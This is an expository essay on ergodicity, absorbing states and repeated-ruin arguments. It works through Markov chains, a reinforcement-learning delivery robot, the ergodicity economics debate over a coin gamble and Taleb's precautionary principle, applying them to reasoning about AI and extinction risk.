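# Ergodicity and irreversible outcomes in arguments about AI risk

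## Averages over time, averages over possibilities, and states with no exit

A changing system is ergodic if the average found by watching one copy for a very long time equals the average over very many copies at a single moment. The idea dates from the nineteenth century, when Ludwig Boltzmann wanted to explain why a gas settles into equilibrium and stays there. An ergodic gas spends time in each region of its possible states in proportion to that region's size, so it is nearly always in equilibrium, which takes up by far the largest region. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ergodic Hierarchy* (2011) recounts how the idea grew into a branch of mathematics, with uses in economics and in the study of chaos and randomness.

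Many arguments about AI risk depend on something close to ergodicity, though the term rarely appears in them. For example, people who expect society to adapt to AI by trial and error assume that it will be able to try again after its errors. Trusting an AI system because it does well on average similarly requires assuming that the average describes the one run people will live through. Whether these assumptions hold depends on how the system in question changes over time, and a few concepts from probability theory are enough to check them.

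### The two averages

Suppose a machine earns some reward at every step. To take the ensemble average, run N copies of the machine side by side, stop them all at step t, add up what they earn at that step and divide by N. As N grows without limit, the result becomes the expected value of the reward at step t. To take the time average, follow a single machine for T steps, add up everything it earns, divide by T, and let T grow. The ensemble average may depend on t, and the time average may depend on which machine one happened to follow. A process is ergodic when neither matters and both averages come out as the same number for almost every history. ("Almost every" allows for exceptions whose total probability is zero, such as a fair coin that lands heads forever.)

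Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) define ergodicity in two ways in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, a tutorial on training machines by reward. Definition 1, the strict version, requires the time average and the ensemble average to match at every step. Definition 2, which they call asymptotic ergodicity, requires them to match only at very late steps. The choice of definition determines whether a world that contains extinction counts as ergodic.

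### A chain, and a diagram with a dead end

A Markov chain moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. *Markov Chains*, a textbook chapter, illustrates this with R. A. Howard's image of a frog on a set of lily pads, whose next jump depends only on the pad it is sitting on. If an agent's actions can change the probabilities, the model becomes a Markov decision process (MDP). Once the agent follows a fixed rule for choosing actions, the process is a Markov chain again.

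LibreTexts' *Ergodic Markov Chains*, part of an open online textbook, models the weather in the Land of Oz, where each day is rainy, nice or snowy. After a rainy day it rains again with probability 1/2, and there are never two nice days in a row. After six days, the chance of rain is 0.400 to three decimal places, whether the starting day was rainy, nice or snowy. In one simulation of 525 days, it rained on 41.3% of them. The share of rainy days over time in that one Oz was therefore close to the 40% of many parallel Ozes that would have rain on a single late day.

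Ismam, a writer on existential risk with a background in insurance, starts from a chain in which one state has no exit. It is a diagram that statisticians use for hospital patients, with three boxes labelled Healthy, Sick and Dead. Arrows run in both directions between Healthy and Sick, and from each of them to Dead. No arrow leaves Dead, so a patient can fall ill and recover any number of times but can die only once.

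A box with no arrow out is an absorbing state. Each arrow carries a rate, and for the arrows into Dead the usual name is the hazard rate: the chance of entering the absorbing state in a given period, for someone who has not entered it before. (The Markov property is a simplification even here. Patients who have been sick for a long time are likelier to die than the newly sick, as Ismam concedes, and the diagram has no place for that.)

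An absorbing state is one that a Markov chain can't leave. LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains* proves that if every state in a finite chain has some route to an absorbing state, the chain eventually enters one with probability 1. For some number of steps m, the chain can reach an absorbing state from any starting point within m steps. If p is the largest chance, over all starting points, of avoiding absorption for m steps, then p is below 1. The chance of avoiding absorption is at most p² for 2m steps and p³ for 3m steps, so it approaches zero as the number of steps grows. The proof requires the transition probabilities to stay fixed. If the chance of absorption at each step keeps falling, and falls fast enough, the process can have some chance of going on forever.

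### What people mean when they say it evens out

A person who says that things even out in the long run may have any of three assumptions in mind: mixing, recoverability or time-averaging.

A system is mixing if its starting point has less and less influence over time, so that histories that began differently become statistically alike. The standard example is a shot of scotch stirred into a glass of water. After enough stirring, every part of the glass holds the same share of scotch, and nobody could tell from a sip where the shot was poured in. Formally, the probability that the system is in state A now and was in state B long ago approaches the product of the two separate probabilities, as it would if the two events were independent.

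According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ergodicity alone does not require the correlations between a system's past and present to fade, only to cancel out on average. For example, a chain that strictly alternates between two states spends half its time in each, yet anyone who knows where it started can tell which state it will be in after a million steps.

A system is recoverable if it can get back to a good state from any state. The alternating chain is recoverable, but the hospital diagram is not. LibreTexts uses "ergodic" for a very similar property, that it is possible to go from every state to every state. Many other books call such a chain irreducible. Some well-known guarantees on regret, the reward a learner misses compared with a chosen standard, assume a property of this sort.

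Time-averaging is the assumption that long-run average performance is what counts. It is a claim about what people ought to care about, which no fact about a system's dynamics can establish. A long-run average does not depend on what happens in any finite period. A machine that does enormous damage in its first thousand steps and behaves perfectly ever after has a perfect time average. Similarly, if time after death is counted without limit, a patient who dies at thirty and one who dies at ninety have the same time average, which equals the value assigned to being dead.

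### The delivery robot

Baumann and colleagues open their tutorial with a delivery robot that earns 100 points for each successful delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps, so a delivery earns 90 points, but it goes through a crowd, and on each trip there is a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps, avoids the crowd and earns 80 points. The direct route therefore averages 0.99 × 90 = 89.1 points for a single trip, more than the safe route's 80. But a robot that always takes the direct route will, with probability 1, eventually be destroyed and earn nothing from then on.

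The robot example doesn't really support the tutorial's general moral, that expected value is a poor thing to optimise if one cares how an individual machine fares. 89.1 is the expected value of a trip that starts with a working robot, and after the first trip the robot may no longer work. To earn anything on trip k, the robot has to survive all k trips, so the expected reward from that trip is 90 × 0.99ᵏ, which is below 80 from the twelfth trip onwards. Over n trips, the expected total is 8,910 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ) for the direct route and 80n for the safe one.

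| Trips | Direct route, expected total | Safe route, total | Chance that the robot on the direct route still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 80 | 99% |
| 22 | 1,767 | 1,760 | 80% |
| 23 | 1,839 | 1,840 | 79% |
| 100 | 5,649 | 8,000 | 37% |
| 500 | 8,851 | 40,000 | 0.7% |

The safe route has the higher expected total from the 23rd delivery, and the expected total for the direct route never passes 8,910, however long a career its owners had planned. (Counting by the clock favours the direct route for longer, since it fits in two trips for every one on the safe route. The totals then cross near step 1,900.)

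So if a robot makes about one delivery a day and has more than a few weeks of work left, the safe route already has the higher ordinary expected value over its whole career. The mistake is to average per trip, as though a new robot were available each morning.

An owner who maximises expected points can do better still by switching routes. The direct route through the crowd gains 9.1 points now but lowers the robot's expected later earnings by 1%. The gain is larger than the loss only when the later deliveries are worth less than 910 points, which is true only for the last eleven deliveries before retirement. The best plan is therefore to take the safe route for years and the direct route for those last eleven deliveries.

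A rule based only on time averages would give the wrong answer for a robot with ten deliveries left. Always going direct scores zero under that rule, but the direct route is the better choice for this robot, with 852 expected points to 800.

Some conflicts between the two averages can't be resolved this way. When each toss of a coin multiplies a player's wealth by a factor above or below one, expected wealth can keep growing however many rounds are played, even though nearly every player's wealth shrinks towards zero.

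### One trap or two

The robot's life on the direct route is not ergodic under Definition 1, because the expected reward on the first trip is 89.1 and the time average is zero. But the definition is strict, and it also excludes many processes that involve no disaster. The weather in Oz is not ergodic either if the story opens on a rainy day, because the chance of rain the next day is then 50% and the long-run share of rainy days is 40%. A process may fail Definition 1 only because it started somewhere other than its equilibrium.

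The robot's rewards satisfy Definition 2, by Theorem 4.2 in the same tutorial. Under that theorem, rewards are asymptotically ergodic for any finite chain that ends up in the same set of states from every starting point and does not cycle through that set with a fixed period. For the robot, that set contains only the wrecked state. Late in the process nearly every copy of the robot is wrecked, so the ensemble average goes to zero, which is the reward in the wrecked state. The time average along each history also goes to zero. The chain also mixes, because every starting point leads to the wrecked state.

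Baumann and colleagues nevertheless later list the robot among the cases where ergodicity breaks, because a chain with an absorbing state is not irreducible. They are right that the chain is not irreducible, but Theorem 4.2 does not require irreducibility.

The habit is older than this tutorial. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) describes a standard balancing task as non-ergodic because it has an absorbing state, reached when the pole drops and the episode ends. The paper also repeats a common illustration, Russian roulette. If many people play one round each, one in six of them dies, whereas one person who plays forever is certain to die. But this comparison changes the number of rounds as well as the number of players. Over the same number of rounds, each person in the group faces the same odds as the person playing alone.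 If everyone in the group played 25 rounds, about one in a hundred would survive, and if they all played forever, none would.

The same paper does warn that an ergodic MDP and ergodic rewards are different things, and one of its examples shows this well. A chain that never leaves its initial state always depends on where it started, but if every state gives a reward of 1 per step, its two averages agree. A second example is meant to show the reverse but fails. It has two states, with rewards of +1 and −1 and equal odds of moving or staying. The variance of the total reward grows without limit, as the paper says, but the total divided by the number of steps goes to zero, and so does the expected reward, so the two averages agree here too.

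In a finite chain, the average over time and the average over possibilities can differ in the long run only if the chain has at least two places to get stuck and those places differ in value. In a classic example from LibreTexts, a drunk man stands on a street whose corners are numbered 0 to 4. At corners 1, 2 and 3 he goes left or right with equal probability. Corner 0 is his home and corner 4 is a bar, and he stays for good at whichever he reaches. From corner 2 he is equally likely to end up at either, and from corner 1 he gets home three times in four.

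If a night at home counts as 1 and a night in the bar as 0, the average over many such men who start at corner 2 settles at one half. But each man's own long-run average is either 1 or 0. The effect of the starting corner never fades, since a man who starts one corner nearer home is more likely to end up there.

| Chain | Does the start stop mattering? | Is every state escapable? | Do the averages agree in the long run? |
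|---|---|---|---|
| Weather in Oz | Yes, in about six days | Yes | Yes |
| Strict alternation | No | Yes | Yes, if a coin toss picks the start |
| Robot on the direct route | Yes | No | Yes, at zero |
| Home or bar | No | No | No |

Whether a process is ergodic depends on the values of its absorbing states as well as their number. After modelling hospital patients, Ismam models humanity as a chain with one ordinary state and eleven absorbing ones, including nuclear war, engineered pandemics and unaligned AI. If all eleven outcomes are equally worthless, the average over time and the average over possibilities converge to the same value, so the process is asymptotically ergodic even though the outcome is bad.

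Adding a permanently secure future as a second state with no exit changes the long-run outcome. If each century carried a 1% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of reaching security (invented figures), half of all histories would end in extinction and half in security, and the long-run ensemble average would describe none of them. Halving the extinction risk would raise the share ending in security to two thirds. If extinction were the only state with no exit, halving the risk would double the expected time to extinction but would not prevent it.

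A process can also be non-ergodic without any risk of catastrophe. Baumann and colleagues imagine sending their robot to either a small town or a big city, with different risks in each and no road between them. The average over both places describes neither, and a policy that maximises that average may be suboptimal in both. This would be true even if the worst possible outcome in either place were a delay.

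## The ergodicity economics dispute over a repeated coin gamble

A player with $100 tosses a fair coin. Heads increases the player's wealth by 50%, and tails reduces it by 40%. Each later toss applies the same percentages to the player's current wealth. Peters (2019), a physicist at the London Mathematical Laboratory, uses this gamble in *The ergodicity problem in economics* to argue that economists have been taking the wrong average for 350 years. His programme is now called ergodicity economics, and reinforcement learning researchers have since used the same gamble. Several economists have replied that Peters misunderstands their theory, and one calls the programme pseudoscience.

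The gamble has no absorbing state, because tails always leaves the player with 60% of the money. The player can always continue and could in principle recover from any run of losses. The two averages still differ, so the gamble can be used to examine what non-ergodicity implies for a decision when no catastrophe is involved.

### One coin, two growth rates

One toss multiplies wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, and the average of those is 1.05. The tosses are independent, so expected wealth grows by 5% a round however long the game lasts. After two rounds there are four equally likely outcomes:

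| Tosses | Wealth, starting from $100 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | $225 | 25% |
| Heads, tails | $90 | 25% |
| Tails, heads | $90 | 25% |
| Tails, tails | $36 | 25% |

The four sums average $110.25, which is 5% growth per round, but three players in four have lost money. One head and one tail, in either order, multiply wealth by 0.9. In a long game heads and tails come up about equally often, so the typical player loses 10% every two rounds, or about 5.1% a round (the square root of 0.9 is 0.949).

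After 100 rounds, expected wealth is about $13,150 and median wealth is 52 cents. About 14% of players are ahead after 100 rounds, but only about one in 7,000 is ahead after 1,000. The expected figure is correct, but more than half of it comes from sequences with at least 71 heads in the 100 tosses, which occur about once in 60,000 attempts.

The two averages can differ here even though the game has no state that a player can't leave, because wealth has no upper limit and so no finite Markov chain describes the game. The ensemble average keeps rising because of ever rarer and ever larger fortunes, while wealth in nearly every individual history falls towards zero.

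The conflict disappears in the logarithm of wealth. Each toss adds ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405 to it or subtracts 0.511, so the expected change is −0.053 a round. By the law of large numbers, the average change per round along almost every history also approaches −0.053. The growth rate of wealth is therefore ergodic in this game, although wealth itself is not. Peters proposes finding an ergodic quantity like this for whatever situation a person is in, and maximising it.

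### How much to stake

Suppose the player may hold some money back and stake only a fraction f of current wealth on each toss. Heads then multiplies wealth by 1 + 0.5f and tails by 1 − 0.4f. The long-run growth rate, in logarithms, is

g(f) = ½ ln(1 + 0.5f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4f).

The slope of g is zero where 0.5/(1 + 0.5f) = 0.4/(1 − 0.4f). Multiplying out gives 0.5 − 0.2f = 0.4 + 0.2f, so f = 0.25. When a quarter of wealth is staked each round, one head and one tail multiply total wealth by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125, an average growth of about 0.62% a round.

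| Stake | Heads | Tails | Expected wealth, per round | Typical wealth, per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | × 1.125 | × 0.9 | +1.25% | +0.62% |
| 50% | × 1.25 | × 0.8 | +2.5% | 0 |
| 75% | × 1.375 | × 0.7 | +3.75% | −1.9% |
| 100% | × 1.5 | × 0.6 | +5% | −5.1% |

Gamblers know the growth-maximising stake as the Kelly criterion, after J. L. Kelly, who published it in 1956 in the *Bell System Technical Journal*. Peters acknowledges both Kelly and William Whitworth, who had connected the geometric mean with gambling in 1870. Peters describes his own contribution as modest, in that he treats these older results as answers to a question about ergodicity.

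Adding up the delivery robot's expected rewards over its whole career was enough to favour the safe route. The table shows that counting every round does not favour caution in the coin gamble, because staking everything gives the highest expected wealth for any number of rounds. Anyone who refuses to stake everything must therefore care about something other than expected wealth.

### Peters's charge against economics

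Economists have had an account of that something since 1738. The older rule, to take the gamble with the greater expected gain, grew out of letters between Pascal and Fermat in 1654. In 1713 Nicolas Bernoulli described a game whose expected payout is infinite but that nobody would pay much to play. Daniel Bernoulli's solution was that people weigh the usefulness of money, and that an extra dollar is less useful the more one already has. If the usefulness of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to wealth, the utility of wealth x is ln x. This began expected utility theory, in which a person picks the option with the highest average utility.

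In the primer *Ergodicity economics*, Collins calculates the expected utility of a single toss for a person with $100 and logarithmic utility. The expected utility of the toss is half of ln 150 plus half of ln 60, or 4.55, and the utility of keeping the $100 is 4.61. The person therefore refuses the gamble, just as a growth-maximiser would.

Peters accepts the formula but thinks the reasoning behind it is wrong. An average over possible outcomes describes what would happen to a large group that shared its winnings, but he says an individual has no such group to share with. In his view, expected utility theory "implicitly assumes that individuals can interact with copies of themselves". In a 2016 article with the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, he had already criticized the theory for assuming that expected values show what happens over time.

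He is right about the effect of sharing. If two players toss separate coins and split the total evenly after every round, the typical loss falls from 5.1% a round to 0.2%. Three players who share typically gain about 1.6% a round. As the group grows, each member's typical gain approaches the ensemble average of 5%.

Peters's alternative to expected utility starts from how wealth, x, grows. A job that pays $2,000 a month beats one that pays $12,000 a year because it adds more dollars per unit of time. This growth is additive, so Peters maximises the average change in x. A savings account that pays 1% a month beats one that pays 4% a year because it adds a larger proportion per unit of time. This growth is multiplicative, so he maximises the average change in ln x. Peters and Alexander Adamou extend the method to a general class of wealth dynamics in *The time interpretation of expected utility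 theory* (2018).

The function this recipe produces plays the same mathematical role as a utility function. In expected utility theory, that function expresses a person's attitude to risk, which may vary from person to person. Peters instead derives it from the dynamics, so the same person should seem bold when betting fixed sums and cautious when betting proportions of wealth.

### Whether expected utility assumes anything about time

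Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, deny that expected utility theory makes the assumption Peters finds in it. The theory concerns a choice between probability distributions. The chooser multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. A person may face such a choice only once, and it need not involve a process over time, so there is no time average to confuse with an expected value. Nobody has to receive the expected utility either, since it may not equal the utility of any possible outcome. The famous justifications of the theory, by Ramsey, von Neumann and Morgenstern, and Savage, do not rely on averages over people or over time.

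The economists are right on this point. Peters's accusation fits someone who maximises expected wealth and believes that the result describes a typical future, but economists have had a replacement for that rule since 1738. Weighting outcomes by their probabilities is a way of comparing risks, and a person can do it while knowing that only one outcome will happen.

Expected utility theory can also handle repeated bets. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, the economics researcher Matt Ford rewrites two rounds of Peters's gamble as a single bet: a 25% chance of losing 64%, a 50% chance of losing 10% and a 25% chance of gaining 125%. The same conversion works for any finite number of rounds, provided that the player cares only about the final sum. The dynamics matter because they determine which final sums are possible and how likely each one is, but utility theory then applies as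 usual. The expected change in log wealth over the two rounds is −0.105, twice the figure for one round.

### Long-run growth as a goal

It is harder to say whether a person with a long game ahead ought to maximise growth. There is a strong argument for doing so. If two players bet on the same 100 tosses, one staking a quarter of current wealth each time and the other staking everything, the first finishes richer about 96 times in 100. That share approaches 100% as the game gets longer, and it does so against a player who sticks to any other fixed fraction too.

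The economist Paul Samuelson argued against concluding that the cautious strategy is better because it finishes ahead more often. A player who finishes ahead more often may still do worse by their own standards, and the bold player in this example has about 38 times the expected wealth of the cautious one. Samuelson criticised the growth rule in 1971, and again in 1974 with Robert Merton. Toda (2023), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, quotes the pair on writers who had hoped the logarithm would supply "an asymptotically exact criterion for rational action". Samuelson and Merton objected that the growth rule agrees with expected utility only for people whose utility is logarithmic.

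Daniel Bernoulli thought that the square root of wealth would also work as a utility function. A person with that utility would narrowly refuse to stake everything on the coin gamble, but would choose to stake half of current wealth on every toss, and at that stake typical wealth does not grow. A person with the more cautious utility −1/x, where x is wealth, would stake about an eighth. For utilities of this family, the best stake is the same in every round, however many rounds remain. Neither person would therefore switch to staking a quarter if the game were made longer, even though in a long game each will almost certainly end up poorer than someone who stakes that much.

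Both players are making a mistake if their aim is to have wealth grow as fast as possible. But the square-root player is giving up a very likely modest gain for a small chance of a huge one, and the cautious player is giving up some growth for protection against bad runs. Calling either of them irrational assumes that they should want the fastest growth, which the law of large numbers does not establish.

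Toda works out the same comparison for an investor who divides money between a safe asset with return r and a risky one with expected return μ and volatility σ. Under the growth rule, the share in the risky asset is (μ − r)/σ². Under expected utility, it is (μ − r)/(γσ²), where γ measures the investor's aversion to risk. The two shares are equal when γ = 1, which is logarithmic utility. With invented but ordinary figures (μ = 7%, r = 2%, σ = 20%), an investor following the growth rule would borrow to hold 125% of wealth in the risky asset. An investor with γ = 2 would hold 62.5%, and one with γ = 5 would hold 25%. The growth rule here involves more risk than many investors would want, although Peters presents it as a warning against recklessness.

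Toda then sets a problem that he doubts the growth rule can solve. A person lives through youth, middle age and retirement, earns an uncertain income, and must decide in each period how much to spend and how to invest the rest. Standard theory has a method for this, but maximising growth alone would mean spending as little as possible until the end, which is not what savings are for. Doctor and colleagues similarly object that people want to avoid temporary drops in income and to spend more while raising children. They add that outcomes that are not quantities have no growth rate.

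The word "pseudoscience" is too strong. Toda uses it mainly because ergodicity economics has produced few testable implications, but he grants that the portfolio formula is testable. Experimenters in Copenhagen have also tested a numerical prediction of Peters's theory that could easily have failed.

Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, describe the programme as old-fashioned growth optimisation with "a new metaphysical justification". They argue that growth-optimal approaches are always incompatible with expected utility theory, and that no general theory of decisions under uncertainty can leave psychology out. This seems to contradict Toda, who finds that the two approaches coincide in the special case of logarithmic utility. But Toda's result holds for one kind of dynamics. Someone who follows Peters through every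 kind must switch from linear to logarithmic utility when the dynamics change, and a person with one stable utility function cannot do that. (Lawson (2022), in *Expected Growth Criterion*, derives the conditions that a person's preferences must meet in order to fit Peters's approach, so that theorists can see where it departs from established models.)

Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and nine co-authors, including Peters, replied in the same issue of *Econ Journal Watch* (2023). They read Ford and Kay as arguing that ergodicity economics works only in the limit of endless repetition, where the growth rate is certain and no risk remains to decide about. They answer that uncertainty is large in the range where their model operates, and that experiments can distinguish between the two theories. In *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics* (2024), Ford and Kay say that the reply misreads them and leaves their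 criticism unanswered.

The coin gamble supports Hulme and colleagues' point about uncertainty. After 100 rounds of staking a quarter of their wealth, a player still has a 31% chance of being below the starting sum. But this point also weakens their argument. If much of the risk remains at any horizon within a person's lifetime, that person has to decide how much the risk matters, and the question can't be settled by what is certain in the limit. People answer it differently, which is why economists use a utility function.

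### Two experiments in Copenhagen

Peters predicts that people will change their attitude to risk when the dynamics of their wealth change. Researchers usually measure this attitude with a parameter η, which describes how cautious a person's choices are. At η = 0 utility is linear and the person ignores risk, and at η = 1 utility is logarithmic. A person who maximises the growth of their wealth should have η = 0 when bets add or subtract fixed amounts and η = 1 when bets multiply wealth, whereas a person with a fixed utility function should have the same η in both settings.

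Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2019), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, tested 18 people, who gambled inside a brain scanner on two days. Participants started each day with 1,000 Danish kroner, about $155. They first watched nine images, each of which added or subtracted a fixed amount of money on one day and multiplied their money by a fixed factor on the other. They then made 312 choices between gambles without seeing the results. Each gamble was a pair of images with equal odds. At the end of the day, the experimenters applied ten randomly drawn outcomes to each participant's money, and participants could go home with as much as $750.

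The estimated η was higher on the multiplicative day than on the additive day for every participant, by an average of 1.001 (95% interval 0.829 to 1.172). A simpler check used the 25 of the 312 choices in which a player with linear utility and a player with logarithmic utility would pick different gambles. On the multiplicative day, participants made the logarithmic choice in 72% of these cases, as Peters would expect. On the additive day they made it in 49%, although he would expect a clear majority for the linear choice.

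Doctor and colleagues raise several objections to this experiment. Multiplication is harder to do mentally than addition, so participants may have been more cautious on the multiplicative day because they were less sure of the odds. The participants received only a final payout, but the analysis treats the result of each choice as though it were paid out immediately. Even a clear refutation of expected utility as a description of behaviour would not surprise economists, who have known of violations for decades and often use prospect theory, a model from psychology, instead.

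Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, ran a larger version that answers part of this. They preregistered the design and main analyses, and planned to stop collecting data once they had at least 50 participants and the evidence passed a set threshold. They kept 58 of 68 recruits, excluding two who did not qualify and eight who had not learned the images well enough. This time participants could always see their wealth, and each of the 160 choices in a session changed it immediately. Their final points determined their payment, which averaged about 500 kroner and could reach 5,000.

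| | Meder and colleagues | Skjold and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 18 | 58 |
| Choices per setting | 312 | 160 |
| Estimated η, additive bets | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Estimated η, multiplicative bets | 1.15 | 1.06 |
| Participants whose η rose | All | All |

In the Skjold experiment, the 95% interval for the multiplicative estimate runs from 0.66 to 1.46, and the interval for the additive estimate includes zero. The standardised effect size for the change in η is 5.98, whereas psychologists usually call 0.8 large. The statistical method inflates this figure, because it pulls each person's estimate towards the group's and so reduces the spread that the change is divided by, but the effect is very large even allowing for that. Personality also matters, since people who were more cautious than others in one setting tended to be more cautious in the other, with a correlation of 0.44.

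Other experiments fit the theory less closely. Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues also compared the two kinds of bet in *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents* (2022). According to Skjold and colleagues, their participants became more cautious with multiplicative bets only under time pressure. Skjold and colleagues also describe a game by Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey in which players chose how much to bet on a coin. The average stake was about 15% of wealth, fairly close to the Kelly stake of 20%, but stakes varied a lot between players and from round to round for the same player.

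The Copenhagen results are good evidence that people adjust their risk-taking within minutes to the kind of bet they face. They are strong evidence against the model in which a person applies one fixed η to every separate choice. They are weaker evidence against expected utility in general, because the second experiment kept the way of analysing choices that Doctor and colleagues had criticised. Suppose a player has logarithmic utility for the final payout and expects to finish a long additive session well ahead. An early gamble over 300 points is small compared with the winnings to come, so the player will seem nearly indifferent to risk. In the multiplicative session, the same player will behave as if η were 1. The player's apparent η would then shift in the direction both experiments found, though not necessarily by a full unit, without any change in utility function.

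The participants were also mostly young residents of Copenhagen who could not lose their own money. Meder and colleagues do not claim that the result holds for other people or other games.

This evidence has little bearing on how people ought to choose. If the average η with multiplicative bets had been 0.5, Peters would have had to revise his description of human behaviour, but he could still have told the participants that their money would grow faster at 1. Since that result would not have refuted the growth rule as advice, the actual result does not confirm it. Skjold and colleagues accurately describe the behaviour as close to optimal for maximising wealth over time, but calling it optimal assumes that this is the goal.

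### Utility at zero

The logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so a growth-maximiser can make strange choices. Doctor and colleagues imagine someone with $10,000 and three rounds to play. In process A, wealth is certain to shrink a thousandfold each round, which leaves less than half a cent. In process B, wealth grows tenfold each round, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance that it shrinks by a factor of 10 to the power 200,000. Process B ends with $10 million more than 99.9% of the time. But measured in powers of ten, the average growth rate is −3 a round for A and about −19 for B, so a growth-maximiser chooses A. A defender of growth maximisation could say that three rounds are far too few for long-run growth to matter, but that defence makes the rule depend heavily on there being many rounds.

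Logarithmic utility is minus infinity at zero wealth. If an option has any chance of leaving a person with nothing, its expected utility is therefore also minus infinity, however large the other possible gains. A person with logarithmic utility would rather keep one cent for certain than double a fortune at a one-in-a-trillion risk of losing all of it.

This is rarely a problem for gamblers who follow Kelly, because they can hold money back. Suppose Peters's coin is changed only so that it wipes out the whole stake in 1% of rounds. Staking everything now has a growth rate of minus infinity, but the best stake only falls from 25% of wealth to about 19%. The gambler survives a wipeout because the other 81% is not staked. People can't hold back part of their life in the same way, so under logarithmic utility they must always refuse a risk to it.

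That advice doesn't help if every option carries some chance of zero. Every option then has an expected utility of minus infinity, so a 99% chance of ruin ranks no lower than a one-in-a-million chance. Long-run growth rates don't distinguish the two either, because both options lead to zero with probability 1 if repeated endlessly.

Ford objects on similar grounds to giving ruin a special status in ethical decisions. A gambler who brings limited cash to a casino may lose it early and have to stop for the night. Running out of cash is an absorbing state for that evening, yet nobody thinks it puts the gambler's choices beyond ordinary analysis. He also argues that if ruin did override everything else, people would have to drop all other concerns to prevent a catastrophic asteroid strike, or admit that they have no way to make decisions in a world where one might happen.

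Giving zero wealth a finite utility repairs the formula. Suppose someone with $10,000 may double it at some risk of losing everything, and treats total loss as equivalent to being left with $1. With logarithmic utility, this person accepts a risk of up to 7%. The limit is 4.8% if total loss is equivalent to being left with one cent, and 13% if it is equivalent to $100. Square-root utility is zero at zero wealth, so it needs no repair, and a person with it accepts a risk of up to 29%. The gamble has the same dynamics in all four cases, but the person's judgement of how bad ruin is differs. Every course of action leaves some risk of human extinction, so the options cannot be ranked by expected utility until someone has judged how bad extinction would be.

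## A small risk of extinction taken again and again

One view is that extinction would be infinitely bad. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) defend this view in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* and draw a policy rule from it. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader known for his books on rare events, and his four co-authors use "ruin" to mean total loss with no recovery. If an action might lead to ruin for society as a whole, they want policymakers to avoid it rather than weigh its harms against its benefits. Anyone proposing such an action would have to show with near-certainty that it is safe.

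### Repetition and infinite harm

Taleb and his co-authors argue partly from repetition. Someone who takes a one in ten thousand risk of ruin once will probably survive, and after 100 such risks the chance of ruin is still only about 1%. But it passes one half at the 6,932nd risk and reaches 99.995% after 100,000. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of ruin "as if it were inevitable".

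This follows only if people who accept the risk once have to keep accepting it. Taleb and colleagues think they do, because if the first exposure was reasonable, another is too. But the delivery robot is a counterexample, since its owner should risk the crowd only on the last eleven trips. Similarly, a patient can accept a one in ten thousand risk from an anaesthetic without agreeing to 100,000 operations. If people treated every risk of ruin as certain ruin, they would have no reason to prefer a single risk of one in ten thousand to a single risk of one in ten.

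The argument works better for habits. In *Nassim Taleb — Meditations on Extremistan*, an interview with the podcaster Joseph Walker from around 2024, Taleb considers the claim that the pleasure of one cigarette outweighs its risk. He answers that nobody smokes just once, so we should evaluate the habit of smoking rather than a single cigarette. He is right, and calculating expected value over a lifetime of smoking leads to the same conclusion.

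The rest of the argument applies even if the risk is taken only once. Taleb and his co-authors measure harm by how much is destroyed and for how long. Extinction lasts forever, so they count its harm as infinite. Any positive probability of extinction then gives an infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh.

They limit the rule to harm that can spread through a whole system and that has fat tails, meaning that a single event can outweigh all the others combined. A nuclear accident can be terrible, but its harm stays mostly local, so they would let policymakers weigh the costs and benefits of using small amounts of nuclear power. They want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can cross with wild plants and can't be recalled. They also reject the objection that their rule would forbid crossing the road, because a pedestrian's death doesn't spread to other people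 and every human life ends anyway.

The blog post *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014) calls the argument mathematically rigorous but "too absolute", and naive about biology. Taleb and his co-authors call objections like the second one the carpenter fallacy, because nobody asks an expert on roulette odds whether he is also a carpenter. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2015), who is generally sympathetic to Taleb, liked this reply, but it is only half right. Probability theory shows what happens to a gambler who keeps betting, while a carpenter may be the better person to ask whether the wheel is level. Likewise, the ruin theorem shows where a repeated hazard leads, but it can't show that a modified tomato or an AI system poses one.

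### Taleb on AI

Taleb does not apply the principle to AI. When Walker asked about it, he said he had "problems with discussing AI in terms of precaution". He did not see how AI would become autonomous and spread, since people can shut down a computer, and he thought the world had bigger problems. Walker suggested that AI might automate AI research and then improve itself. Taleb replied that he would wait to see whether it could, and that if it could, people should worry and impose constraints. He also said that nobody can put constraints on research ahead of time. (In a 2026 interview with Bloomberg, which The Asia Business Daily's *AI Boom Nearing Its End?* summarises, his warnings about AI concerned share prices and possible bankruptcies among software companies.)

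This is hard to reconcile with the 2014 paper, which argues that evidence of ruin always comes too late to act on and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the action. Taleb could reply that the principle covers only harms that can spread, and that he saw no way for harm to spread here. He also treats research differently from release, since he opposes planting modified crops in the open but not studying them in a laboratory. But in Walker's scenario the danger starts during the research, and a constraint imposed only once AI has begun to improve itself may come after the event it was meant to prevent.

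### What repeated risk adds up to

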